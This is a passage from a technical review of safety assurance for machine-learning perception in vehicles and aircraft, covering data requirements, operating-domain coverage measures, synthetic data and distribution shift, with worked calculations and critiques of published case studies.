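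MLR2 is ambiguous in a different way. If 0.90 is an average over a test set that spans all the conditions, a detector can reach it through good daytime results while failing at night, as in the earlier example with 9,900 day images. MLR2 prevents this only if it requires the detector to reach 0.90 in each condition separately.

### The five data requirements

AMLAS groups data requirements under four properties taken from an earlier literature survey. Relevance is how well the data represents the operating environment and the system's sensors. Accuracy concerns errors from collection, processing and labelling. Balance means enough samples of each class, and completeness means that all the conditions in the robustness requirement occur in the data. Paterson and colleagues give one or two requirements for each property and sketch how a developer might argue that the data meets them.

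| Requirement | Property | What the data must satisfy | Evidence offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR1 | Relevance | Images sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera | A different camera with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| DR2 | Relevance | Only road signs found on UK roads | German images, from which the team removes those with irrelevant signs |
| DR3 | Accuracy | Boxes that contain the entire stop sign, even if something obscures it | Trained labellers and random checks |
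| DR4 | Balance | Equal numbers of samples for each sign in the Highway Code, the official British road rules | Rare wildlife signs merged into one class, surplus speed signs left out |
| DR5 | Completeness | Samples for each viable combination of the listed conditions | Synthetic images to make up a shortage of heavy rain |

The German images show how a dataset can meet a requirement but miss its purpose. Once the team has removed the irrelevant signs, the dataset meets DR2 as written. But Germans drive on the right, and most of their signs stand on that side of the road, so a network could learn to expect stop signs there, a shortcut like the one produced by the hospital X-rays. A requirement covering the layout of UK roads as well as their signs would have exposed this problem. Mirroring the photographs would move the signs to the left but also reverse their lettering. Filtering also can't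 add signs that exist only in Britain, so the dataset would fail DR4 for each of those signs until someone photographed it.

DR1 has a similar weakness. Two cameras with the same number of pixels can differ in lens distortion and response to glare. The phrase "sufficiently representative" also does not define a test that a reviewer could apply.

DR3 sets a minimum size for a box but no maximum, so a box around the whole image would comply. It also does not cover signs without a box. If the labellers skip every sign held up by a road worker, all the remaining boxes can still satisfy DR3.

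DR4 requires equal numbers of images per class, which is odd for this hazard because one image of each sign would satisfy it. AMLAS's principle is that each class needs enough samples to meet the safety requirements. Merging deer and cattle warnings is harmless, but if the rare class were the stop sign, merging it with "give way" would defeat SR1 while still satisfying DR4.

For DR5, the developers mark the level of rain, fog and so on in each image, then count the images. This is the easiest of the five to check, although "medium" fog needs a definition, perhaps a visibility in metres, so that two people mark the same image alike. The ranges give well over a thousand combinations. The repair with synthetic rain also needs checking, because one image generator worked so badly for the pedestrian detectors of George and colleagues.

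The larger gaps appear when the data requirements are checked against the safety requirements. SR2 limits false detections, and Paterson and colleagues mention trees and advertising boards that a detector might mistake for a stop sign, yet no data requirement covers such objects. SR1 extends to 80 metres, but distance is not among the listed conditions, so a dataset in which every sign stands ten metres from the camera could satisfy DR5. Paterson and colleagues present the five requirements as examples, which excuses the omissions. AMLAS also requires a written justification that the data requirements are sufficient, and a reviewer could use it to catch both gaps. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that how to justify the four properties from a safety perspective is still an open question.

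### A pedestrian crossing and a real dataset

Several of these gaps are smaller in an earlier case by some of the same researchers. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) considers a car in a British town, in daylight and variable weather. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must identify the pedestrians on the crossing or within a metre of it. The detector must not miss any pedestrian in more than one frame in five, and it must place each one within 50 cm of their true position.

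Gauerhof and colleagues derive the 50 metres from the stopping distance, but their stated reasoning doesn't produce that figure. They assume a speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by about 20 km/h each second on a damp road, so it stops in three seconds. By the formula v²/(2a), the car travels only 25 metres in that time. It would travel 50 metres in three seconds without braking. The figure may still be sensible, since the error is on the safe side and the same car needs 46 metres when braking at a gentler 3 m/s².

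From the detector's requirements, they derive 14 data requirements under the same four properties. Some go further than the stop-sign set. One requires a range of distances from the crossing, and another requires images that show the effects of system faults, such as a scratched lens. Every pedestrian must have a correct label, and each box must contain the whole person and be no more than 10% too large in either dimension. For someone 1.8 metres tall, that is 18 cm, well within the 50 cm error allowed for the detector. Without such a limit, an error in the label could hide an error in the detector.

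Gauerhof and colleagues then compared a real dataset, JAAD, with the 14 requirements. JAAD is a public collection of videos of pedestrians, filmed from cars in North America and Eastern Europe. They declared only two requirements satisfied, the ones for image format and camera position. The videos contain no Pelican crossings (a British type with traffic lights), no fog, no runners, and nobody with an umbrella. They also lack people with disabilities and people of different skin colours. Most of the pedestrians are very close to the car, though the decision to brake is made at 50 metres. There was little information on how the labels had been checked.

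They also trained a detector on these videos. Its log-average miss rate was 8% for unobscured pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Distant people look small, so the detector did worst roughly where the list had shown that data was scarce. This doesn't prove that the shortage caused the misses, because small figures are harder to detect anyway, but it does show that a written list can help people find likely weaknesses before they train a network.

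Even so, two of the judgements look generous or uninformative. Gauerhof and colleagues warn that camera lenses differ in distortion, darkening towards the corners and colour errors, but they accept the image format on resolution alone, although the JAAD videos came from consumer cameras. The dataset does include snow, in which the detector missed fewer of the small pedestrians (39%), but the snow is only on the ground, not falling. All five completeness requirements also contain the phrase "sufficient range" without a number, so a more lenient reviewer could have passed several that these reviewers failed.

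### From a failure rate to a threshold

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, by Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), tries to supply the missing numbers. The system it studies keeps a car in the centre of its lane on an American highway at 31 m/s, using a network that detects the lane markings. The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane 3.7, which leaves 0.95 metres on each side. The probability that the car leaves its safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The paper derives from this a requirement for the perception system. The probability that its estimate of the car's sideways position is wrong by more than 0.66 metres for over 143 consecutive frames must not exceed 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

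To get from there to a score for the network, Shahbeigi and colleagues model a run of errors. They assume that errors persist, so that the chance of failure grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame, and they require the probability of failure over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They report that the chance P of an error in a single frame must then be below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. They don't print the equation, but this product reproduces their answer:

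P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

If this is the model, it is flawed, because with P = 0.027 the factors exceed 1 from the 76th frame onwards, and probabilities can't exceed 1. Capping them at 1 would raise the permitted P to about 0.24 and lower the required accuracy by some 20 percentage points, to about 0.76.

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive 0.973 but select 0.889, citing protection elsewhere in the system and offline validation results, without a further calculation. That allows errors in 11.1% of frames, about four times the 2.7% they derived. If the validation results came from the network under development, the requirement would partly reflect what the network could already do. The position requirement also has a mistake in its units. It limits the mean squared error to 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres. A mean of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical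 error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the car can tolerate.

These faults are easy to find because each requirement refers to its justification, which is an advantage over a 0.90 given without one. The study also has a sound method for covering conditions. Engineers set performance requirements for a small part of the ODD, such as a sunny highway, then add conditions such as rain one at a time until the parts cover everything that affects the network. If they leave out a condition, such as the outside temperature, they record that they considered it irrelevant. The dataset would need examples for each part, but Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the dataset requirements to future work, so their chain ends at the network's scores. The two chains that do reach the data don't end in a calculated number.

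### What practitioners could not specify

Engineers in industry describe the same gap. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. Eight came from five companies, and two were academics with industry experience. The companies included a carmaker, a developer of automated driving, and firms in telecommunications and industrial cameras. The interviews yielded 117 statements about the difficulty of specifying training data.

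Six interviewees said that they lacked requirements for the variety of the data or criteria for its completeness. A developer of automated driving functions asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" and had the same question about rain and snow. Another developer had been told to collect data in varying weather and wondered what that meant. A third interviewee said that a requirement that images shall contain a road doesn't specify what kind of road. Four people reported a lack of guidelines for selecting data, which Heyn and colleagues attribute partly to undocumented habits that had developed over time. Five found little help in the safety standards their companies used. One of them explained that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, gives failure rates for hardware but treats software purely as a matter of process.

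The question about darkness has no single answer, which may be why nobody could give one. A dataset that represents operation needs the same share of night images as the car will encounter in use, while a balanced one may need far more. The number needed for training also depends on the network, as Pavlitska and colleagues showed with their detectors. Engineers therefore could not derive the amount from SR1 alone. The safety requirement can specify how well the detector must work in the dark, but developers have to find out by experiment how many images achieve that.

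*An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ten interviews and adds a survey of six people at a meeting of a related research project. All six agreed that researchers should find new ways to specify variety and completeness, but this is weak evidence because people at such a meeting are unlikely to say otherwise.

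*Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) gives better corroboration from a separate set of interviews. It reports seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. The interviewees could often link a car's function to the accuracy its perception system needed, but found it much harder to derive requirements for data and labels from that accuracy. One described a series of handovers, from system requirements to developers to data, in which "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". Another could measure an image's sharpness but couldn't predict from it how well a network would perform. A third asked how to define coverage for child pedestrians, whether by the size of the box, the surroundings, or the variety of the children themselves.

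The researchers recruited participants largely through their own contacts and an open call to the Swedish car industry, so neither study shows how common these problems are elsewhere. But both studies agree with the published cases about where the difficulty lies.

Some of the teams that Habibullah and colleagues interviewed work in the opposite direction. They begin with rough requirements, test the system, and collect more images wherever it performs badly, such as at night or in snow. This is a reasonable way to find out how much data a condition needs, provided that somebody has listed the condition. Paterson and colleagues mention a decision-support system for prostate cancer that was developed with an AMLAS safety case, but nobody identified one of its hazards until it was deployed. The system could correctly classify a sample as positive and still mark too little of the diseased tissue.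 The developers had to go back to the hazard analysis, because no data requirement derived from the original list of hazards would have covered that failure.

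## Measuring how well a dataset covers the operating conditions

The completeness requirement for the stop-sign detector, DR5, requires samples of every viable combination of the listed conditions. To check this, developers list the parameters of the ODD and divide each one into bins. A bin can be a named level, such as "no rain", or a range of a continuous quantity, such as visibility between 100 and 200 metres. They then combine the bins, remove combinations that can't occur, and assign every image to the combination it shows. Coverage is the share of the remaining combinations with at least one image.

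Assigning the images to bins takes work because photographs aren't labelled with conditions such as fog level. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), which describes how to plan an urban driving dataset by looking for what existing data lacks, considers taking the weather from an online service and road details from OpenStreetMap. It warns that this information may be less accurate than what the recordings themselves provide. If the weather service reports rain for an hour when the street stayed dry, the image goes into the wrong bin and makes a gap in the dataset look filled.

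### Counting the stop-sign conditions

Paterson and colleagues give four levels each for rain, fog and glare angle, and three each for ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations for each type of sign. A detector for 50 types would need 86,400.

The word "viable" in DR5 reduces the number of combinations by excluding those that can't occur. If the developers assume that only a low sun causes glare, they will rule out the three glare angles in the dark, which removes 432 combinations and leaves 1,296. But oncoming headlights also cause glare, so the developers would wrongly leave out some of the hardest night scenes. A reviewer should be able to see and dispute each exclusion, because it rests on an assumption about what can occur.

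Data from ordinary driving is unlikely to fill the table. If each of the six levels in a combination occurs independently in one image in ten, all six appear together in one image in a million. Real conditions are linked (rain usually brings poor light), so some combinations are more common than this and others are rarer.

Measured coverage also depends on the width of the bins. With only four levels of fog, images with 60 and 190 metres of visibility may fall in the same bin, so a dataset containing only the second would appear to cover both conditions. Splitting every level of rain, fog and glare in two would expose such gaps but make the table eight times as large, with 13,824 combinations.

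### Covering pairs instead of full combinations

Testers of conventional software have the same problem, and their standard way of dealing with it is combinatorial testing. They require every combination of levels of any t factors to appear somewhere in the set, rather than every combination of all the factors. This is called t-way coverage, or pairwise coverage when t = 2. An image of an undamaged, half-hidden sign in heavy rain, light fog and darkness, without glare, covers 15 pairs of levels, one for each pair of the six factors.

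| What must appear in the dataset | How many there are | Images needed, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every level of every factor | 21 | 4 |
| Every pair of levels | 183 | 16 |
| Every triple of levels | 847 | 64 |
| Every full combination | 1,728 | 1,728 |

Of the 183 pairs of levels, 48 are between two four-level factors, 108 are between a four-level and a three-level factor, and 27 are between two three-level factors. Rain and fog alone have 16 pairs, and each image can show only one of them, so covering all the pairs takes at least 16 images. Covering the pairs that involve other factors may take a few more.

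Going from 1,728 images to about 16 assumes that most failures come from interactions between a small number of factors. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, states this assumption. Suppose the detector fails only when it is dark, the fog is heavy and the sign is half hidden. A pairwise set will contain each pair of these conditions, but it may have no image with all three, so testing could miss the failure.

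*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) measured how often models that answer questions about photographs fail when both the photograph and the question are altered, despite passing when only one is. Wan and Wang altered each photograph in 20 ways (five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors, then tested all 400 combinations. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes, but it got 28.7% of these questions wrong under at least one combination. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the figure was 25.8% of 658 questions. Fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed, so the average score on them would still have been above 99.4%.

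Wan and Wang also tried pairwise sets, treating the kind and the strength of each change as four separate factors. Twenty-five combinations can then cover every pair of factor values. On average, such sets found 53% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 57% for Qwen3-VL. Twenty-five random combinations would have found about 43%, and trying the strongest changes first found 65% and 68% respectively.

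Pairwise coverage missed failures in this study because Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of a change as separate factors, so a set could contain blur with typing errors at only one strength of each. If they had treated "strong blur" as one level of a single factor, pairwise coverage would have required all 400 combinations and found every failure. The stop-sign table combines kind and strength in this way, with "heavy fog" as one level. The study is therefore good evidence against testing conditions one at a time, but it doesn't show whether pairs are enough, since no test combined more than two changes.

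Developers can also use combinations to compare two datasets. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, describe two collections of satellite images for training models to recognise aircraft. A model trained on the larger collection (21,151 images) lost accuracy on the smaller one (10,849 images), but a model trained on the smaller collection lost none on the larger. They explain this with set difference combinatorial coverage, the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. This is one case explained in hindsight, but the measure takes little computation. For the stop-sign detector, developers could use it to list the combinations that appear in the verification data but not in the training data.

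### A network that avoids collisions

The most detailed worked count comes from the German Aerospace Center. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, studied VerticalCAS, an experimental neural-network system that tells a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. European aviation guidance calls for evidence that testing has covered the whole ODD, and they wanted a repeatable way to produce it. They divided the system's five inputs into bins:

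| Input | Range | Bins | Bins after abstraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | ±1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | ±3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | nine kinds | 9 | 1 |

The full table has 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 states. Stefani and colleagues cut this to 192,000 by reducing two inputs to a single bin each. They did so because the other aircraft flew level in all their simulations and because, they argued, the previous advice does not describe the geometry of the encounter.

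They then removed states by physical reasoning. The first rule excludes altitude differences that the aircraft can't close in time. At 3,200 ft/min, their own aircraft moves about 53 feet each second, and they count a vertical separation below 100 feet as a near collision. With τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that still matters is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × τ)

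With ten seconds left, the first rule's limit is 633 feet. At about 26 seconds, it reaches the full 1,500 feet, and beyond that the rule excludes nothing. The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. The first rule removes about a fifth of the states and the second removes half of the rest, leaving 76,416.

Stefani and colleagues compared this table with 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The data filled 6,455 of the 192,000 states (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62%). Low coverage was unsurprising because they had not designed those simulations for it. Still, nearly two million rows fell into a few thousand states, which shows that a dataset's size is a poor measure of its coverage. The list of 74,415 empty states is more useful than the coverage figures, because engineers can turn each state into the starting values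 of a new simulation.

The claim that the reduction preserves all safety-relevant combinations is too strong. If an aircraft is descending away from traffic above it and the network wrongly tells the pilot to climb, that advice could create a conflict where there was none. The second rule removes the states in which a test would catch this error. Because of the abstraction, even 100% coverage of the 76,416 states would also provide no evidence about how the network handles a climbing intruder, and a state could count as covered after a test with only one of the nine kinds of previous advice.

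The study counts test scenarios rather than training examples. The same method can count the examples in a training set and list its gaps, but a filled state then means something different, because each test produces a result for its state, while a single training example contributes only a small share of the average loss. How fully the bins describe the input also depends on the network. VerticalCAS receives five numbers, so its bins divide up every possible input. The stop sign detector receives millions of pixel values, and the six factors describe only the scene, so two photographs in the same bin may have little in common.

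A companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), shows why developers should count combinations of parameters and not just single parameters. The researchers checked each VerticalCAS parameter separately, using slightly different ranges, and found that the data filled 89.65% of the altitude bins and 100% of the time bins. Anyone who saw only these figures would think the dataset nearly complete.

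The same paper also compares the shape of the data with a target distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Here P(x) is the share of cases the target assigns to bin x, and Q(x) is the share in the data. The divergence is zero when the two match. For altitude it was 1.04, and the researchers treat anything from 0.5 upwards as a failure. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target spread over the full range of ±2,800 feet. The target was an expert's assumption and the 0.5 threshold is a rule of thumb, so the judgment that the data failed is only as reliable as those two choices. But the example shows the difference between coverage and representativeness, since almost every bin had data in it and the proportions were still far from the target. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*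 (2026) therefore proposes attaching probabilities to the list of conditions, so that developers can compare a dataset with both the conditions and their probabilities.

### Hulls, spheres and densities

For continuous parameters, developers can treat each sample as a point in space instead of using bins. The simplest geometric measure is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the points. If fog varies along one side of a square and darkness along the other, four photographs at the corners have a hull that fills the square, so measured coverage is 100% even with no image of light fog at dusk. Adding images inside the hull doesn't change the measured coverage, and the hull becomes hard to compute with many parameters.

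Another measure draws a sphere around each sample and adds up the space inside the spheres. The result depends heavily on the radius and can exceed 100% when spheres overlap. Stefani and colleagues summarise a comparison by Hirschle and colleagues, who prefer a density estimate. This places a smooth bump on each sample and adds the bumps together, so the estimate is low in regions with few samples.

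Density estimates work well for finding regions with few samples in data such as altitudes and speeds. They are less suited to the stop-sign table because they need a distance between any two samples, and nobody can say how many metres of visibility equal the step from minor to severe damage. Bins don't require such a distance, but their edges are sharp and somewhat arbitrary.

### Coverage inside the network

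Conventional software has a second kind of coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run. Ashmore and Banks (2021) explain in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* that if the tests for every requirement pass but some code has never run, then a requirement is missing, the code does something unnecessary, or the tests are incomplete.

Neuron coverage adapts code coverage to neural networks. A neuron is a small unit in a network that outputs a number, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one input. Ashmore and Banks conclude that none of the properties that make code coverage work apply here. There is no complete set of requirements to test against, and the link between a neuron's activity and the network's behaviour is indirect and poorly understood.

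Experiments also cast doubt on coverage measures based on a network's internal activity. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons, so the share of neurons activated can't distinguish a good dataset from a poor one. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared seven internal coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, over 210 configurations of model, dataset, measure and test-set size. It concludes that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. For one measure, based on how unusual the network's internal activity is compared with training, coverage rose with the number of faults in only three of 30 configurations for two of the networks.

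*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) tries to improve neuron coverage by measuring the joint activity of whole layers instead of single neurons. It reports a substantial correlation between this measure and a test set's ability to reveal defects. However, the proposal has drawn a critical review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), so it would be unwise to rely on the measure in a safety case.

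Internal measures may still be useful for comparing datasets. Ashmore and Banks suggest using them to compare how a network represents its training and verification data. If verification images of hand-held signs produce activity unlike any seen in training, developers have found a gap, even though nobody listed hand-held signs among the operating conditions. The comparison holds only for that network, since retraining changes the neurons. A difference in activity also doesn't mean the network will get those images wrong.

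### Deriving the operating conditions from data

All the counts above start from an ODD that somebody has written. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) instead derive the ODD from recorded conditions. They argue that experts can't foresee how the parameters of a complex system depend on one another, especially when weather is involved.

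Their method gives each recorded sample an influence that fades with distance. For a single parameter, the influence of sample i on a condition x is

α_i(x) = exp( −(x − x_i)² / (2w_i²) )

where w_i is a width. They combine the influences as α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)), and x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. Suppose a car has recordings at visibilities of 200 and 400 metres, and someone wants to know whether 300 metres is inside. With a width of 50 metres, each sample contributes 0.135 and the combined value is 0.25. With a width of 100 metres, each contributes 0.61 and the combined value is 0.85. If the threshold is 0.5, the width alone determines the answer. Christensen and colleagues therefore derive the widths from the data, set the threshold using samples held back for the purpose, and shrink any region that takes in a sample known to lie outside the ODD.

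The method follows curved boundaries that a convex hull would cut across. However, using it to measure coverage is circular, because training data that defines the ODD also covers it almost by construction. If a car has never recorded fog, its ODD will exclude fog and its dataset will appear complete.

There are two ways to avoid this circularity. One is to enforce the ODD derived from the training data, using a monitor that hands control back to the driver when conditions fall outside it. The claim that the data covers the ODD is then true and useful, although the system may be unavailable on many November mornings. The other is to derive the ODD from records collected independently of the training set, such as weather and traffic logs for every road the car will use, and then measure how well the training set covers it.

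### What a full table leaves out

Both Stefani and colleagues and *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) point out that a combination counts as covered once it contains a single sample. In a test set, the network may get that sample wrong without changing the coverage figure. Even a correct answer is evidence about only one sign in one street. How many samples each combination needs is a separate question for the argument in the safety case. Coverage is most informative when it is low, because an empty combination is definite evidence of a gap.

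A more awkward problem is that coverage measures leave out any factor missing from the list of labels. Sahu and Carlan examined a network that marks railway tracks in pictures taken from the front of trains and trams. The test images came from a public dataset, RailSem19, and contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, a pairwise coverage of 99.7%. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with no label for fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the network's score, which measures the overlap between marked and true track areas, fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Adding a "fog" label to the list would have exposed the gap in coverage without running the network.

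The stop-sign table has the same weakness, since it omits distance and signs held by road workers. A team could fill all 1,728 combinations without noticing either gap.

A partial remedy is to check how much of the recorded data the listed categories cover. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on route planners for automated vehicles, describes this as one of two kinds of coverage proposed by de Gelder and colleagues. The other is how much of the ODD the recorded data covers. For the stop-sign detector, someone could take 1,000 random frames from real drives and note whatever doesn't fit the table. If 30 of them show signs held by hand or mounted on a lorry, the table needs another factor. This check works only for features that a person would notice, so it would not have caught the traces by which the pneumonia network recognised each hospital.

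### Filling gaps with synthetic data

Once developers have listed the empty combinations, they can try to generate the missing samples. How well this works depends on the kind of input. It is straightforward for VerticalCAS, because the input is a few numbers and a simulator can start an encounter from any of the empty states. A generated encounter is as good as a recorded one if the simulator reproduces the aircraft's motion accurately.

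Simulators can also supply camera and laser-scanner data with exact labels, although rendered images contain only what someone has modelled. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that generates such data from several viewpoints, such as a vehicle and a roadside post. A detector's performance depends strongly on whether its training and test images share a viewpoint, and developers can use generated data to test what happens when the viewpoints differ.

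Generated training images can fill a bin without helping the network. George and colleagues found that images from one generator made a pedestrian detector worse at night, while images from another made it better, although both would have filled the "night" bin equally well.

Generated test images need more caution, because a failure on an unrealistic image may never happen on the road. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to images of German traffic signs, the share of stop signs that a network missed rose from 3.33% to 32.6%. Snow may be that hard for the network, or the artificial flakes may hide more of the sign than real ones do. They also generated images to trigger combinations of neuron activity that were absent from the test set, and the network missed 98.33% of the stop signs in them. Such a high miss rate suggests that these images are unlike anything a car will encounter.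 Sahu and Carlan leave open whether synthetic data can replace collected test data.

A single example doesn't cover a bin, even when the changes are realistic. In Wan and Wang's experiment, some questions passed each change applied alone and all 25 combinations at maximum strength. Of these, 14.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4% for Qwen3-VL failed under another combination in the set. Wan and Wang generated each strength separately, so a milder version could put a typing error in a different word than the strong version did. A detector that copes with one rendering of the heaviest rain may similarly fail on a different rendering of lighter rain.

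In Wan and Wang's study, two people checked 300 of the altered questions and agreed that all of them had kept their meaning. A team that generates rainy photographs could check a random sample in the same way, to see whether each box still fits its sign and whether the rain looks realistic. It should also count real and generated images separately. If 1,600 of the 1,728 combinations have images but 400 of those have only generated ones, a reviewer needs to know both numbers.

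## Distribution shift between the dataset and operation

A dataset can cover every combination on the developers' list and still differ from what the car encounters on the road. Developers collect images over a limited period in a few places, but the car drives for years wherever its owner takes it. Distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the development data and the operational inputs. Some shifts are harmless, but others cause a detector that satisfied SR1 to stop satisfying it.

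### Inputs, class frequencies and meanings

Write P(x, y) for the probability of meeting input x together with the correct label y. There is a shift if this probability differs between development and operation. It splits into two factors in either of two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

P(y|x) is the probability of the label given the input, and P(x|y) is the probability of the input given the label. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) lists the three usual types of shift, each of which changes one factor and leaves the other unchanged.

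In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) doesn't. For example, if developers collect most of a car's training images in summer, a larger share of its frames will be dark in winter than in the dataset. A stop sign in a dark frame is still a stop sign, but the detector may miss it.

In label shift, P(y) changes but each class looks the same as before. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 95% of the frames that contain one and falsely reports a sign in 1% of the others. In a town where 10% of frames contain a stop sign, 10,000 frames give 950 correct reports and 90 false ones, so 91% of reports are correct. On country roads where 1% of frames contain one, 10,000 frames give 95 correct reports and 99 false ones, so more than half are false. The detector's error rates are the same in both places, but a decision component that developers tuned in town will brake too often for signs that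 aren't there when it runs on country roads.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the correct output for the same input changes. A network trained on British speed signs learns that "50" in a red circle means a limit of 50 miles per hour. In France the same sign means 50 km/h, so a car that applies the British meaning drives 30 km/h too fast.

Real shifts usually combine several types. The trip to France, for example, also changes the scenery and how often each sign appears. The types still need different remedies. After a covariate shift, developers can add new images to the old ones, but after a concept shift, some of the old labels are wrong for the new place.

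### When only the mix of conditions changes

Suppose the detector finds the sign in 98% of day frames and 80% of night frames, and 90% of the test frames come from daytime. Its overall detection rate is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%

which satisfies SR1. If half the driving in winter takes place in the dark, the rate becomes

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 80% = 89.0%

The same network now violates SR1, although neither condition has become harder. It satisfies the requirement only if night frames make up no more than a sixth of the total. Developers can do this calculation for any mix of day and night without collecting new images, provided that the night frames on the road resemble those in the test set. In effect, they weight each test result by its condition's share of frames in operation divided by that condition's share of the test set. Here a night frame counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and a day frame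 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times.

If the test set has no fog, the weight for fog would require dividing by zero, and there is no result to weight. Suppose fog makes up 5% of operation and the rest keeps the original mix. The overall rate is then

0.95 × 96.2% + 0.05 × a

where a is the unknown detection rate in fog. Since a can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, the overall rate lies between 91.4% and 96.4%, and nobody can tell whether the detector satisfies SR1. For someone driving through fog only a matters, and the test results put no limit on it. Even this calculation needs somebody to have thought of fog and estimated its share.

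### Measured losses on the road

Comparing a model's score on familiar data with its score on new data overstates the effect of shift if the new data is harder for any model. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets that made such tests routine, gives the example of counting wheat heads in photographs. If wheat grows more densely in the new region, even a model trained there will score lower. Pavlitska and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the training images and keeping the test images the same.

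Xu did the same with images from the same collection, BDD100K. Xu trained each detector on 40,000 images and tested it only on night images.

| Day images in training | Night images in training | mAP50 at night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 | 0 | 31.8% |
| 35,000 | 5,000 | 41.9% |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 43.4% |
| 25,000 | 15,000 | 44.1% |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 45.5% |

Leaving out night images lowered the score by 13.7 points, or 30% of the score achieved with the balanced set. Xu used a single random seed, so the small differences between the last three rows may be noise. The first step is much larger and close to the loss that Pavlitska and colleagues measured for their small detector.

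Other reported losses are larger. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on night and bad-weather images from another collection, ACDC (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*). mAP50 was 50 to 63% lower at night than on clear BDD100K images, 19 to 35% lower in rain, 16 to 24% lower in snow and at most 3% lower in fog.

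The place, the camera and the traffic may have changed along with the weather, so Mahin and colleagues' design doesn't isolate the effect of the environment, although they write that it does. Night is also hard even for a detector trained on it, so Xu's 30% is probably a better guide to how much of a night-time loss comes from missing data. The result for fog is also doubtful. One detector's score for buses rose from 0.54 in clear weather to 0.66 in fog, on a test set with 23 buses, presumably because the foggy scenes were easier in some other way. Artificial fog did lower the score of Sahu and Carlan's railway network, which they tested on a fixed set of images.

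### Measured losses in hospitals

Hospitals differ in their scanners, patients and procedures, so researchers often measure the effect of shift by testing a network on data from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. In *WILDS*, a network that looks for tumours in tissue samples was right 93.2% of the time at hospitals that had supplied training data and 70.3% of the time at a new one. *WILDS* chose datasets with large drops in accuracy, so drops of this size may not be typical.

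Reviews give a better idea of the usual size of the loss. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found six suitable studies, with a median loss of about 0.03 in AUC. They also cite an earlier review of 86 algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost 0.10 or more. These figures may be too low, because most developers never test on outside data, and groups with stronger methods may have been more willing to do so. Only 18.8% of the studies covered by *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* used outside data.

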